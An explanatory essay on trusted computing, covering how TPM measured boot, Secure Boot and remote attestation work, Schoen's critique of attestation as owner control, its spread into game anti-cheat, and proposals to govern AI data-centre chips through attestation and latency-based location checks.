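# What trusted computing's history predicts for governing AI through commercial security hardware

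## How a computer proves what software it is running

Trusted computing is a set of techniques for checking what software a computer is running and using the result to control access to data or services. It combines ordinary cryptography with a small amount of hardware that the computer's main software cannot rewrite. The best-known example of that hardware is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that most business PCs have carried since roughly 2003. Related designs control which operating systems a PC will start (Secure Boot), which devices can play a film (digital rights management, or DRM) and which websites a browser accepts as genuine (public key infrastructure, or PKI). Companies adopted these designs for commercial reasons and later used them to enforce rules on the machines' owners. Governments and researchers now propose a similar step for the processors that train and run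 artificial intelligence.

All of these designs involve the same three parties. The owner possesses and runs the machine. The signing authority holds the keys used to approve software, devices or websites. The verifier checks the machine's proof from outside and decides what to allow. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. A company that manages its own laptops is both owner and verifier, while someone watching a rented film at home is only the owner.

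*Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the case for a separate chip to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus software runs in the same memory as the programs it looks for, often with the same privileges, so malware that gains those privileges can switch it off and hide. Other malware attacked the firmware (the built-in code that starts the machine) or the boot loader (the small program that the firmware runs to start the operating system), and antivirus products rarely checked either. PCs had nowhere outside main memory to keep a record. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, wanted a chip that added no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. That limit largely explains why the TPM is a passive chip that responds to commands from software, stores very little, and does not inspect the computer on its own.

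### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that yields a given hash, or two files that share one. Changing even one character of a file will almost certainly change its hash. To check that a large program is the expected one, it is therefore enough to compare its 32-byte hash with the expected hash.

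What is feasible changes over time, though. The older TPM 1.2 relied on the hash function SHA-1, and finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash should have taken about $2^{80}$ attempts. An attack in 2005 cut that to $2^{69}$, and by 2013 Osborn and Challener put it at around $2^{61.5}$. The chip's data structures had no room for a longer hash, so the consortium had to redesign how the TPM stores keys. The next version, TPM 2.0, lets manufacturers swap algorithms.

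A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a program, the signer hashes it and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the program, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

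This still leaves open whose key it is. Anyone can make a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) points out. To deal with this, a certification authority checks that a name and a public key belong together, then signs a small file containing both, called a certificate. The authority's own key needs the same kind of backing, which may come from another certificate, signed with a key that may have its own certificate. This certificate chain must end at a key that the checker already holds and accepts without further proof. A public key infrastructure (PKI) is the whole system that issues and maintains these certificates and revokes them when something goes wrong, withdrawing trust from keys that people once accepted.

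A root of trust is a component that everyone assumes is correct and on which all later checks rest. It might be a key, a chip, or a small piece of start-up code in read-only memory. If it is faulty, those checks will not reveal the fault, because they all depend on it being sound.

### How the TPM keeps its record

A TPM contains a set of special registers, typically 24. Software cannot set one of these registers directly. It can only extend it, which means giving the TPM a new hash to mix into whatever the register already holds:

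$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two strings end to end, and $m$ is the hash of the component about to run.

Start-up works as a relay. At power-on the boot registers hold zeros. A first piece of firmware, which the manufacturer should have write-protected, hashes the next piece, extends a register with the result, and only then runs it. That piece does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call the process measured boot, and each hash a measurement. If components with hashes $a$, $b$ and $c$ run in that order and share a register, the register ends up holding

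$$H(H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b) \,\|\, c).$$

Altering the middle component changes the final value even if its neighbours stay the same, and so does running the components in a different order. Nor can a malicious component clean up after itself. Its predecessor hashed it before it ran, and although it can extend the register further, getting back to the innocent value would take an input that hashes to a chosen output, which nobody can feasibly find. (Osborn and Challener justify this by treating the hash function as one-to-one. Strictly speaking no function from long inputs to short outputs is one-to-one, but the scheme only needs collisions to be out of reach.)

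The final value is an unreadable string, so the firmware also keeps a log of what it measured and in what order. Anyone can apply the formula to the log and check that the result matches the value in the register. The log can sit in ordinary memory because a forged entry would produce the wrong value. By convention, different registers cover different things. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a reference list for Linux developers, lists register 0 as covering the core firmware, register 4 the boot loader and register 7 the state of Secure Boot.

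All of this depends on the first piece of code to run. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, notes that a TPM does not collect measurements and that another component has to supply them. If the start-up code supplies a false hash, the chip stores it. The root of trust for the record is therefore the TPM together with that code.

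### Sealing a key and reporting to a stranger

Sealing ties a secret to the record. Software gives the TPM a key, such as the one that decrypts the disk, and specifies the register values under which the TPM may release it. The TPM encrypts the key under its root key and returns the encrypted block, which the computer keeps on its disk because the chip has little storage. At the next start, software passes the block back, and the TPM releases the key only if the registers hold the specified values. Copying the block to another computer does not help, because that computer's TPM has a different root key.

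Somebody has to know the correct register values in advance, and every legitimate update to the boot loader changes them. The UAPI Group describes a policy that avoids this problem by accepting any register state signed with a particular key. But whoever holds that key then has a say in which software the policy accepts, a decision that had been the owner's alone.

Remote attestation sends the record to another party, the verifier. The verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it to the computer. The TPM hashes its register values together with that number and signs the result with an identity key used only for this purpose. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the register values with those it accepts. Without the random number, a compromised machine could resend an old report from before the compromise.

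Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the party that evaluates the report from the "relying party" that acts on it. One of their examples of a relying party is a bank that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state. Often one organisation does both jobs, in which case the simplest name for it is the verifier.

A hash distinguishes one program from another but doesn't show whether a program is good or bad, as Schoen explained in *Trusted Computing*, an early critique from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The verifier makes that judgement when it chooses which hashes to accept. A safe program will fail if its hash is not on the verifier's list, while one with a serious bug will pass if its hash is listed. The buggy program will keep passing even after an attacker exploits it, because the measurement was taken before the program ran.

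### Secure Boot blocks, the TPM records

Secure Boot, part of the UEFI industry standard for PC firmware, acts earlier by preventing unapproved software from starting. Before the firmware runs a boot program, it checks the program against two lists. According to the US National Security Agency's guide for system administrators, *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware checks the forbidden list first and blocks the program if it finds a match. Otherwise, it checks the allowed list and runs the program only if it finds a match there. Two types of keys determine who may edit the lists, but the firmware uses neither to decide whether a boot program may run.

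| Part | What it does | Who usually holds or updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys; one per machine | The PC maker |
| Key exchange keys | Authorise changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft and the PC maker |
| Allowed list (DB) | Holds certificates and hashes of software that may run | Microsoft and the PC maker |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Holds revoked certificates and hashes of software that may not run | Microsoft |

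The right-hand column follows Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025). Owners can replace these settings with their own, and NSA publishes instructions for doing so, but it also says that most owners find Microsoft's decisions good enough and that custom settings are hard to maintain. Linux systems commonly start through a small Microsoft-signed program called shim, which adds another list that Linux distributors control. Microsoft's original certificates, from 2011, expired between June and October 2026. A PC that missed the replacements still starts, but it can no longer receive updates to its forbidden list, so its protection becomes outdated.

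Secure Boot and the TPM are easy to confuse. NSA warns that some administrators take working disk encryption or attestation as proof that Secure Boot is on, when it may well be off. Secure Boot acts locally and cannot prove its state to an outsider. The TPM can prove it, because the firmware records the Secure Boot keys and lists in register 7, but only if the verifier asks for that register. Osborn and Challener rate measured boot, which produces these records, as much more comprehensive than Secure Boot. It does cover more, but a record has no effect until someone withholds something because of what it shows.

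### The same parts in films, websites and rented computers

DRM places a secret inside a device in its owner's possession. Typically, a film publisher encrypts the film, and a licensing body gives decryption keys to player makers in return for a promise that their players will follow certain rules, such as making no copies. The customer then has both the encrypted film and a player containing the key, so the design works only while the customer cannot extract the key. Attestation allows a stricter version. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases the key to a machine-learning model only after the customer's device has proved its state, and they include the customer among those who might try to inspect the model.

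When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate. The browser follows the certificate chain up to an authority on its list of accepted authorities, and shows a warning if the chain doesn't lead to one. Here the certification authorities are the signing authorities, and the browser is the verifier, acting for the user. The companies that maintain the lists have power over both, because they decide which authorities browsers accept. An authority dropped from the major lists can no longer issue certificates that are of much use to a public website. In the basic design, any authority on the list can vouch for any site.

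Confidential computing is meant for a customer who runs sensitive work on somebody else's machine, usually in a cloud data centre. The processor sets aside memory that other software cannot read and produces a signed report of what is running inside it. The customer checks the report before sending the data or the key that unlocks it. Schoen described a PC version of this memory protection, called "memory curtaining", which was meant to shut out even the operating system. In the cloud, the customer is the verifier, and the hardware keeps out the machine's owner. The root of trust is the processor, so the customer still has to trust the company that made it. Some AI chips now support confidential computing too.

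### One altered boot loader, step by step

Suppose an accountant does an employer's work on a privately bought Windows laptop. The accountant is the owner. Microsoft is the signing authority, because the firmware accepts the Windows boot loader on the basis of Microsoft's certificate on the allowed list. The employer is the verifier. Malware then alters the boot loader.

If Secure Boot is on, the firmware does not run the altered boot loader, because the file no longer matches Microsoft's signature and its hash is not on the allowed list. If somebody has switched Secure Boot off since the accountant set up the laptop, the firmware does run the altered boot loader, but first it hashes the file and extends register 4 with the result. Because the hash is new, register 4 ends at a different value. Register 7 also changes, because it reflects the Secure Boot setting.

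BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, sealed the disk key to the old register values. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, it uses register 7 on PCs that meet certain conditions and registers 0, 2, 4 and 11 on others. Here registers 4 and 7 both hold the wrong values, so the TPM withholds the key on either kind of PC. BitLocker then goes into what Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* calls recovery mode, in which the user has to enter a recovery password to reach the data.

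The accountant finds the password, types it in, and Windows starts. The laptop then tries to connect to the employer's server, which sends a random number for the TPM to sign along with its registers. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes the checks that follow. An attestation service replays the log to check that it produces the signed register values, confirms that the identity key belongs to a genuine TPM, and checks whether the security features are in the expected state. The signature is valid and the log matches the signed values, but they show that Secure Boot is off and the boot loader is unfamiliar, so the employer's access rule blocks the laptop. The malware could have edited the log to hide the change, but then the replay would not have matched the signed values.

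The accountant could override the disk lock with the recovery password, but no password overrides the employer's server, so the accountant can only restore the approved software or persuade the employer to accept something else. The result would have been the same if the accountant, rather than malware, had changed the boot loader, say to try another operating system. Schoen's main complaint about attestation was that it works as well against the owner's changes as against an intruder's.

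### Why anyone would regulate AI through chips

The usual argument for governing AI through hardware is that computing power is much easier to track than data, algorithms or finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat that infrared imaging can pick up. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and regulators can set thresholds in numbers of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Few companies can manufacture the chips, so a rule that binds those few reaches most of the supply. But none of this shows what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish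 AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari also warns that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough for hardware controls to work is getting shorter, while the most ambitious controls still need years of development.

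## When a security feature becomes a means of control

The accountant's TPM kept the disk key away from malware, which the accountant wanted. It also supplied the report that led an employer to reject a laptop the employer did not own. The second use is a control function, which means a use of a security feature to enforce someone else's rule on the owner.

Whether a security feature is a means of control depends on who sets the rule, whether the owner can override it, and what the owner would lose by refusing it. If the owner sets the rule, the feature is ordinary protection, however strict it is. If an outsider sets it but the owner can override it and still get the service, the rule is only a default. An off switch doesn't count as an override if using it means losing the service. The outsider's power depends largely on how much the owner would lose by refusing. A rule is hardly control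 if refusing it means losing a small discount, but it is close to an order if refusing means losing a bank account.

A company can impose a control function without any law by changing what its servers accept. A legal mandate is enforced through courts and penalties, with or without hardware, but a law can also require the hardware itself. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002, with later postscripts), the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman pointed to a proposed US law that would have required all computers to support trusted computing.

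DRM is different again, because film and music publishers wanted it from the start to restrict the people who would own the players, so it didn't have to be repurposed. The TPM's buyers paid for it for their own reasons, which makes a control function easy to introduce later, because most owners already have the hardware by the time a verifier demands proof.

### Schoen's argument, premise by premise

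Schoen made the best-known case against attestation in 2003. His argument starts from the fact that nobody at the other end of a connection could tell what software PC owners were running, an advantage the owners had barely noticed. Some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, so customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. When Microsoft's own MSN site briefly refused rival browsers, their users got in the same way.

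Attestation removes that uncertainty. An owner can decline to send a report but cannot send a false one.

Owners and verifiers often want different things. An accurate report helps both of them if they want to catch malware, but it helps only the verifier if the verifier wants to make sure that customers see its adverts or stay off a rival's software. The designers made no exception for the second case, so attestation reports an owner's changes to the machine's software just as it would report an intruder's.

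Supporters of trusted computing argued that nobody has to attest. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), Schoen replied by comparing attestation to voting, an analogy he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot be punished for how they voted because they cannot prove it. If polling stations offered optional receipts, an employer could demand to see them, and declining would look suspicious. Similarly, once most customers can attest, a company can turn away those who can't or won't without losing much business. Those customers end up worse off even though they never opted in. Schoen concluded that any verifier with enough market power could dictate what software people run.

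A year later Schoen argued that much the same could happen without anyone intending it. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004) considers who has to do the work of making different systems compatible. Someone has to examine an unfamiliar system before a verifier accepts it, and the obvious place to start is with the systems most people use. Developers of less popular software used to do the compatibility work themselves. The volunteers behind Samba, for instance, studied how Windows file servers communicate and wrote a compatible substitute without Microsoft having to do anything. With attestation, that effort achieves nothing until the verifier adds the new program to its list, so the work shifts to the verifier, which has the least reason to do it.

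The reasoning holds up, but the conclusion depends on two conditions that were not met in 2003. Verifiers have to want the reports badly enough to turn away customers who don't supply them, and nearly all customers have to be able to supply them.

### An owner who can overrule the report

In the December 2003 magazine column *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen asked the industry for a remedy called owner override. It would let an owner who is physically at the machine make the TPM sign register values of the owner's choice instead of the real ones.

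Suppose a bank admits only customers who use an approved browser, and one customer prefers a different browser. Sitting at the PC, the customer enters the owner's password and selects the values that the approved browser would have produced. The TPM signs them, and the bank lets the customer in. Malware that had tampered with the browser could not do this, because it requires the password and physical presence at the PC, so the bank would still see the altered values. The signature would now mean only that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, rather than that nobody had changed it at all. Employers would keep control over the machines they own, since they would hold the owner's password.

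The bank can't tell an honest report from an overridden one, so a report from a dishonest owner is no more reliable than the owner's word. Schoen accepted this objection and listed what would be lost, including any prospect of using attestation to stop cheating in online games.

The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, in *Owner Override*, thought the proposal was too weak to stop a company from locking out rivals, since the company could seal a secret to its own program and accept only programs that know the secret. He also thought it was too strong, because it would defeat every service that has to guard against its own users, not just DRM. Bechtold suggested a legal rule under which verifiers would always get true reports but could refuse a customer only for security reasons. A messaging company could then turn away an unsafe program, but not a rival's program that was just as safe. Bechtold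 recognized that a company could easily pass off a commercial motive as a security concern.

Probably the strongest objection to an owner override came from members of the Trusted Computing Group, as Schoen reports. A company may want to bind itself. If it needs a partner's trade secrets, it can offer to keep them on machines that enforce the partner's conditions, and the offer is worth more if the company can't go back on it. An override would prevent the company from making such a binding promise.

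Schoen responded with designs meant to let partners keep using attestation while making it impractical to demand from the general public. One design made the TPM's signatures slow to check. If each check took ten minutes of processor time, an employer could check 50 laptops in about eight hours, while a company with ten million customers would need about 190 years of processor time to check each customer once. A rich company could still spread that work over thousands of processors, so slow signatures would discourage mass checks without preventing them. The group adopted neither the override nor slow signatures, and the TPMs in today's PCs have neither.

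### "The chip is only a tool"

David Safford of IBM Research, writing in a personal capacity, had answered an earlier group of critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He compared the chip to encryption, which terrorists can also use but few people would ban for that reason. He called DRM "stupid" and said it was only one possible application. Owners could disable the chip, or even unplug IBM's version. Its designers had not tried to protect it against physical attack by the owner, which serious DRM would have required.

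Safford's most telling point was that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys, because no customer had asked. Each chip has a unique endorsement key, and a manufacturer that records these keys can later confirm that a signature came from a genuine TPM. Without such a record, a stranger had no good reason to believe an IBM laptop's report, so in 2002 the control function was in the specification but barely existed in practice.

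Safford was right about the hardware then on sale, but calling the chip neutral left out some of the alliance's plans. Schoen quotes its white paper of January 2000, which set the goal of putting hardware-based trust in every PC and gave the example of a service provider checking a subscriber's machine before delivering content. The argument that the chip is optional shows that users can turn it off, but doesn't address what they would lose by doing so. By 2004 the industry had addressed that loss in draft principles. It condemned coercing people into using the TPM, but made an exception where coercion was "completely appropriate". It also suggested that a bank that did without attestation might not stay solvent for long, although Schoen observed that banks were already doing without it.

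### How the chip reached almost every PC

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the Trusted Computing Group's predecessor, in 1999. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001), the alliance expected its first customers to be large companies with many branch offices that wanted to keep their data in-house. In *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, Microsoft says it invented the attestation and sealing features.

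IBM moved first, and by late 2002 it had been selling desktops and ThinkPad laptops with an earlier security chip for over two years. Safford explains that a chip on the circuit board appealed to companies because it saved them from buying separate smart cards and readers. In February 2002 IBM said that it could ship hardware built to the alliance's specification from April (Gonsalves, 2002, *Trusted Computing Gear to Make Spring Splash*). When the Trusted Computing Group took over in 2003, IBM was still the only company selling such products, according to Tech Monitor. David Grawrock, one of the TPM's designers, recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that persuading manufacturers to build the chip into their machines was itself a task.

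The TPM then spread quickly. HP and Dell followed IBM, and by 2005 it was hard to find a business PC without one, according to *History of the TPM*, a chapter in a technical handbook on the chip. Servers began to include it around 2008. PC makers bought the chips, and business customers paid for them in the price of the machine, whether or not they had any use for them.

Disk encryption gave TPMs a use. Microsoft introduced its BitLocker encryption with Windows Vista in November 2006. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* describes a large financial company that worked out that encrypting every disk cost far less than losing one unencrypted laptop. Its chief executive wanted above all to stay out of the headlines about data breaches. SC Media's *Crypto chip* reports that other buyers worried about weak passwords and about not knowing which machines were on their networks. It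 put the number of PCs with a TPM at more than 100 million.

Public money came next, when the US Department of Defense told its agencies in July 2007 to buy computers with a TPM wherever one was available. Consumers came last and had the least say. From July 2016 Microsoft's certification rules required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0, switched on, in new Windows 10 PC models, and in 2021 Microsoft required the chip for Windows 11. So the people who paid for the TPM were mostly companies protecting their own data, then taxpayers, then home users who had probably never heard of it, and none of them bought it to let a stranger inspect their PC.

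For years, hardly any outsiders tried to use the TPM to control other people's computers. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman, who had called trusted computing "treacherous computing", judged the TPM a total failure as a way of enforcing DRM and saw no immediate reason to leave it out of a computer. By 2022 he had changed position again, because TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation. Streaming companies, meanwhile, rely on the graphics processor to enforce DRM, the security engineer Matthew Garrett argues in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (2025). According to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (2025), few programs outside the operating system used the TPM even in December 2025, partly because programmers find it hard to work with.

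For about two decades, Safford's description fitted the ordinary PC better than Schoen's. But as the chip spread, more owners each year could supply a report if someone demanded one, which gradually removed one of the obstacles to Schoen's prediction.

### Disk encryption, work laptops and games

The three tests give different answers for uses that look alike technically.

| Use | Who sets the rule | Can the owner override it? | What refusing costs the owner | Control function? |
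|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption on one's own PC | The owner | Yes, with the recovery password | Protection if someone steals the PC | No |
| Attestation on a company's own laptop | The company, as owner | Yes | Nothing the company wants to keep | No |
| Attestation on a private laptop used for work | The employer | No | Access to work systems | Yes |
| Attestation for an online game | The publisher | No | Some or all of the game | Yes |

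Disk encryption is the clearest case, but an owner who never saved the recovery password has no override in practice. A routine firmware change can then lock that owner out as effectively as it would a thief.

A company that runs checks on its own laptops is enforcing its own rules on its own property, which Schoen did not object to, though staff may well feel controlled. Attestation also works best technically on company machines. In *Yes for DRM*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, a reader using the name Cyberax (2025) points out that a company can install the software itself and so knows what the measurements should be, whereas nobody can work out the right values in advance for an arbitrary PC. The same check becomes a control function when the employer applies it to a machine that the employee bought.

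Competitive games are the hardest case, because many of the players bound by the rule want it. Cheating has become a billion-dollar market, with sellers offering subscriptions to regularly updated tools, according to Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026), and it can drive away enough players to make a game unprofitable. In 2004, Schoen himself cited games as an example of a fairly benign use that most players would endorse. Even the volunteers behind Netrek, an old open-source game, let only approved copies of the program connect to their servers, although they also wanted outsiders to be able to write their own versions. Each player gains when the others cannot override the check, so an override would be useless if everyone had it and would amount to cheating if only one player did.

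Riot Games began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot from Windows 11 players of its shooter Valorant in 2021. Riot may use the TPM mainly to enforce bans, a simpler purpose than attestation. Another LWN reader, excors (2025, *Yes for DRM*), thinks the chip serves chiefly as a hardware identity that is hard to fake, so that a banned player can't just open a new free account. Riot's League of Legends also needs TPM 2.0 on Windows (Kicevski, 2026, *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*). Riot has since added an incentive by letting its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, load only when needed on Windows 11 PCs that pass six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

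Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, tightened its rule in stages:

- In August 2025 it switched the checks on without enforcing them and announced that the next game, Black Ops 7, would require both features (Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025)).
- In November 2025 the requirement took effect on PC (Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025)), and in December the company extended it to the free game Warzone (Activision's December update).
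- In February 2026 it added a stronger check through Microsoft's cloud attestation service for ranked matches (Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026)).
- In June 2026 it moved every player who failed that check into a separate pool, with one mode to play in each game (Activision's June update).

Some games let the PC check itself and report the result, but cheats can fake an all-clear, as Activision's September 2025 update explains. Activision brought in Microsoft because an outside verifier is much harder to fool. The same risk of false reports makes owner override unacceptable to a verifier.

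Refusing also affects other players. If one member's PC does not comply, Activision treats the whole party as having failed, which gives friends a reason to press the person who is refusing. Some owners fail even though they are willing to comply. Certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during attestation even when the owner has switched everything on. A firmware update fixes the error, but in September 2025 some motherboard makers had not yet released one. Activision says it passes such faults on to manufacturers, but only the manufacturers can fix them.

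### Did it reduce cheating?

Activision's figures are impressive but not conclusive. During the Black Ops 7 beta in October 2025, the company said it had stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in and that fewer than 1% had got into a match, according to GamingBolt's *Call of Duty* (2025). Activision later said that nearly 99% of beta matches were free of cheaters and that the median detection time was under three matches.

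PC Gamer's *Activision anti-cheat team goes on another victory lap* was sceptical of the 99% figure, with some reason. A company can count only the cheaters it detects, so "cheater-free" means that it found none. A short beta also gives cheat sellers little time to adapt. More importantly, Activision introduced the hardware requirement alongside new machine-learning detection and faster bans, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the TPM and Secure Boot. In February 2026 Activision said only that the "vast majority" of matches since launch had been free of cheaters. Its June update reported that nearly two-thirds of the players it had temporarily banned for using controllers that automate aiming came back without them, but it gave no before-and-after comparison for attestation.

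The Battlefield series, which required both features before Activision did (Devine, *Call of Duty*), does not give clearer evidence of their effect on cheating. In August 2026, Battlefield 6's developers were resuming strict enforcement of TPM 2.0 while also revising how they calculate the share of matches affected by cheating (taiga, 2026, *『BF6』シーズン4アンチチート強化、TPM 2.0の厳格化を再開*). Changing the measure makes it harder to tell what the enforcement does. The requirement probably makes cheating harder, since it removes some ways of hiding from the anti-cheat software, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

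That has not stopped it from spreading. In December 2026 the game ROB RUN required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot of players joining its "premium servers" (Patskan, 2026, *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide*). On Linux, events have partly followed Schoen's argument about minority systems. Epic Games says that its anti-cheat software offered weaker protection on Linux, and that this is why many developers kept their games off it and why its own Fortnite is still missing. In October 2026 it published a list of what Linux distributions must support for a stronger version of the software. Epic, as the verifier, eventually did the work to accommodate a smaller platform, but it also set the conditions.

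Microsoft is making such checks easier for other companies. In November 2026 it announced Windows baseline protection, which gives a PC a single pass or fail grade that apps can read. Fowler (2026) warns in *Windows 11 Will Soon Grade Your PC's Security* that owners should pay attention if they have switched off a Windows protection to get an old driver or an overclocking tool working. The games launcher Battle.net and the software company Adobe are among the first names linked to the feature, and TechSpot expects a general release in 2027 (*Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security*, 2026). Activision spent most of a year building and tightening its own system, but after that release, a company that wants to set a similar rule may only have to read the grade.

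## What AI chips already contain and the controls proposed for them

AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, already have close equivalents of the parts Activision used to check players' PCs. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Many of their security features exist to reassure companies that rent the chips from a cloud provider. Policy researchers would like to use the same features to help verify or enforce rules about how the chips are used. A feature in or on an AI chip that does this is called a hardware-enabled mechanism.

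### What customers get from the security features

Nvidia's H100 is probably the best-documented example of an AI chip with built-in security hardware. Ansari describes a start-up process much like a PC's. The factory fuses keys into each GPU, the chip checks the signature on its firmware before running it, and it can then issue a signed report on its own state. The main difference is that only Nvidia signs the firmware. A PC's owner can replace Microsoft's keys with some effort, but a GPU's owner can't replace Nvidia's.

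| Feature | What it does | Why customers want it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | The chip rejects built-in code that lacks the maker's signature | One tenant can't leave altered firmware behind for the next |
| A key in each chip | The chip can sign statements that no other chip could sign | It proves that the hardware is genuine |
| Confidential computing | Protects data and models in memory from the machine's operator | A hospital can rent chips without showing its records to the cloud provider |
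| The maker's attestation service | Compares a chip's report with the values the maker expects | Customers don't have to keep their own list of correct values |
| Usage counters | Record operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use | Programmers can find out why a job runs slowly |
| Fleet Intelligence (optional Nvidia software) | Shows an operator its GPUs, their health and their integrity | Large operators run thousands of chips at several sites |

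Under many of the proposed controls, a government or the chipmaker, rather than the customer who rents the chip, would verify the chip's signed report. The chip would sign the same kind of report, but the verifier would use it for a different purpose.

The existing features were not built for that purpose, and they have two weaknesses. First, Ansari reports that confidential computing on the H100 generation does not cover jobs spread over many GPUs, though Nvidia has said that later chips will support them. The most advanced training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, so H100s can be used to verify small jobs but not the runs that regulators care most about. Second, engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so the counters are only as reliable as the firmware.

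### From optional tool to condition of supply

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as free software. In a May blog post, the company gave operators three reasons to install it, none of which was export enforcement: to see all their GPUs in one view, to monitor their health and to check their integrity cryptographically (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

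On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It apparently remains optional for everyone else.

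Reports disagree about when the rule starts. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Nvidia imposed it on the day of the announcement, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia's wording, "will require", fits the second account better.

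For these providers, Fleet Intelligence now looks like a control function. Nvidia sets the rule, and a provider that refuses presumably puts its supply of Nvidia chips at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud providers similarly had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. It is less clear whether an owner could override the software. The software is open source, so owners can study and alter their own copies, and EconoTimes says it judges location partly from data the server supplies about itself. A report would be hard to fake only where it depends on a key inside the chip.

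Nvidia made the change in about a year, whereas business PCs had included TPMs for about 18 years before Riot required one for Valorant. Nvidia could move faster because it makes the chip, writes the software and sells to companies that have few good alternatives.

Some of those companies are willing to cooperate. In November BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion more likely. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if a promise to install Fleet Intelligence helps customers get approval, "we're going to do it". Much as with Schoen's polling-station receipts, once some buyers offer proof to get a licence, a buyer who declines looks worse than before.

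### Timing a reply from Singapore

The proposal closest to general use is location verification, which means checking which country or region an exported chip is in. The favoured method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The exchange works like remote attestation: a trusted server at a known place sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server also times the reply. Because only that chip has the key, a different machine closer to the server can't answer for it. (Whether the key stays in the chip is a question for the history of circumvention.)

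Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond. If $t$ is the time for the whole round trip and $v$ is the signal's speed, the distance $d$ between server and chip can be at most

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It may be much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment also take time.

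Suppose the server is in Singapore and an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre 20 km away. A signal takes 0.2 milliseconds to get there and back, which leaves plenty of time for other delays within a 10-millisecond limit. If somebody has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip takes 26 milliseconds even along a straight cable, so the chip will miss the limit however fast its owner's equipment is.

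The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply leaves its location uncertain. A chip in Singapore that waits 26 milliseconds before answering looks as though it could be in Shenzhen, and a slow network produces the same result. If one chip answers slowly one afternoon, the cause is probably the network. A verifier would have more reason to act if a whole shipment kept failing for weeks.

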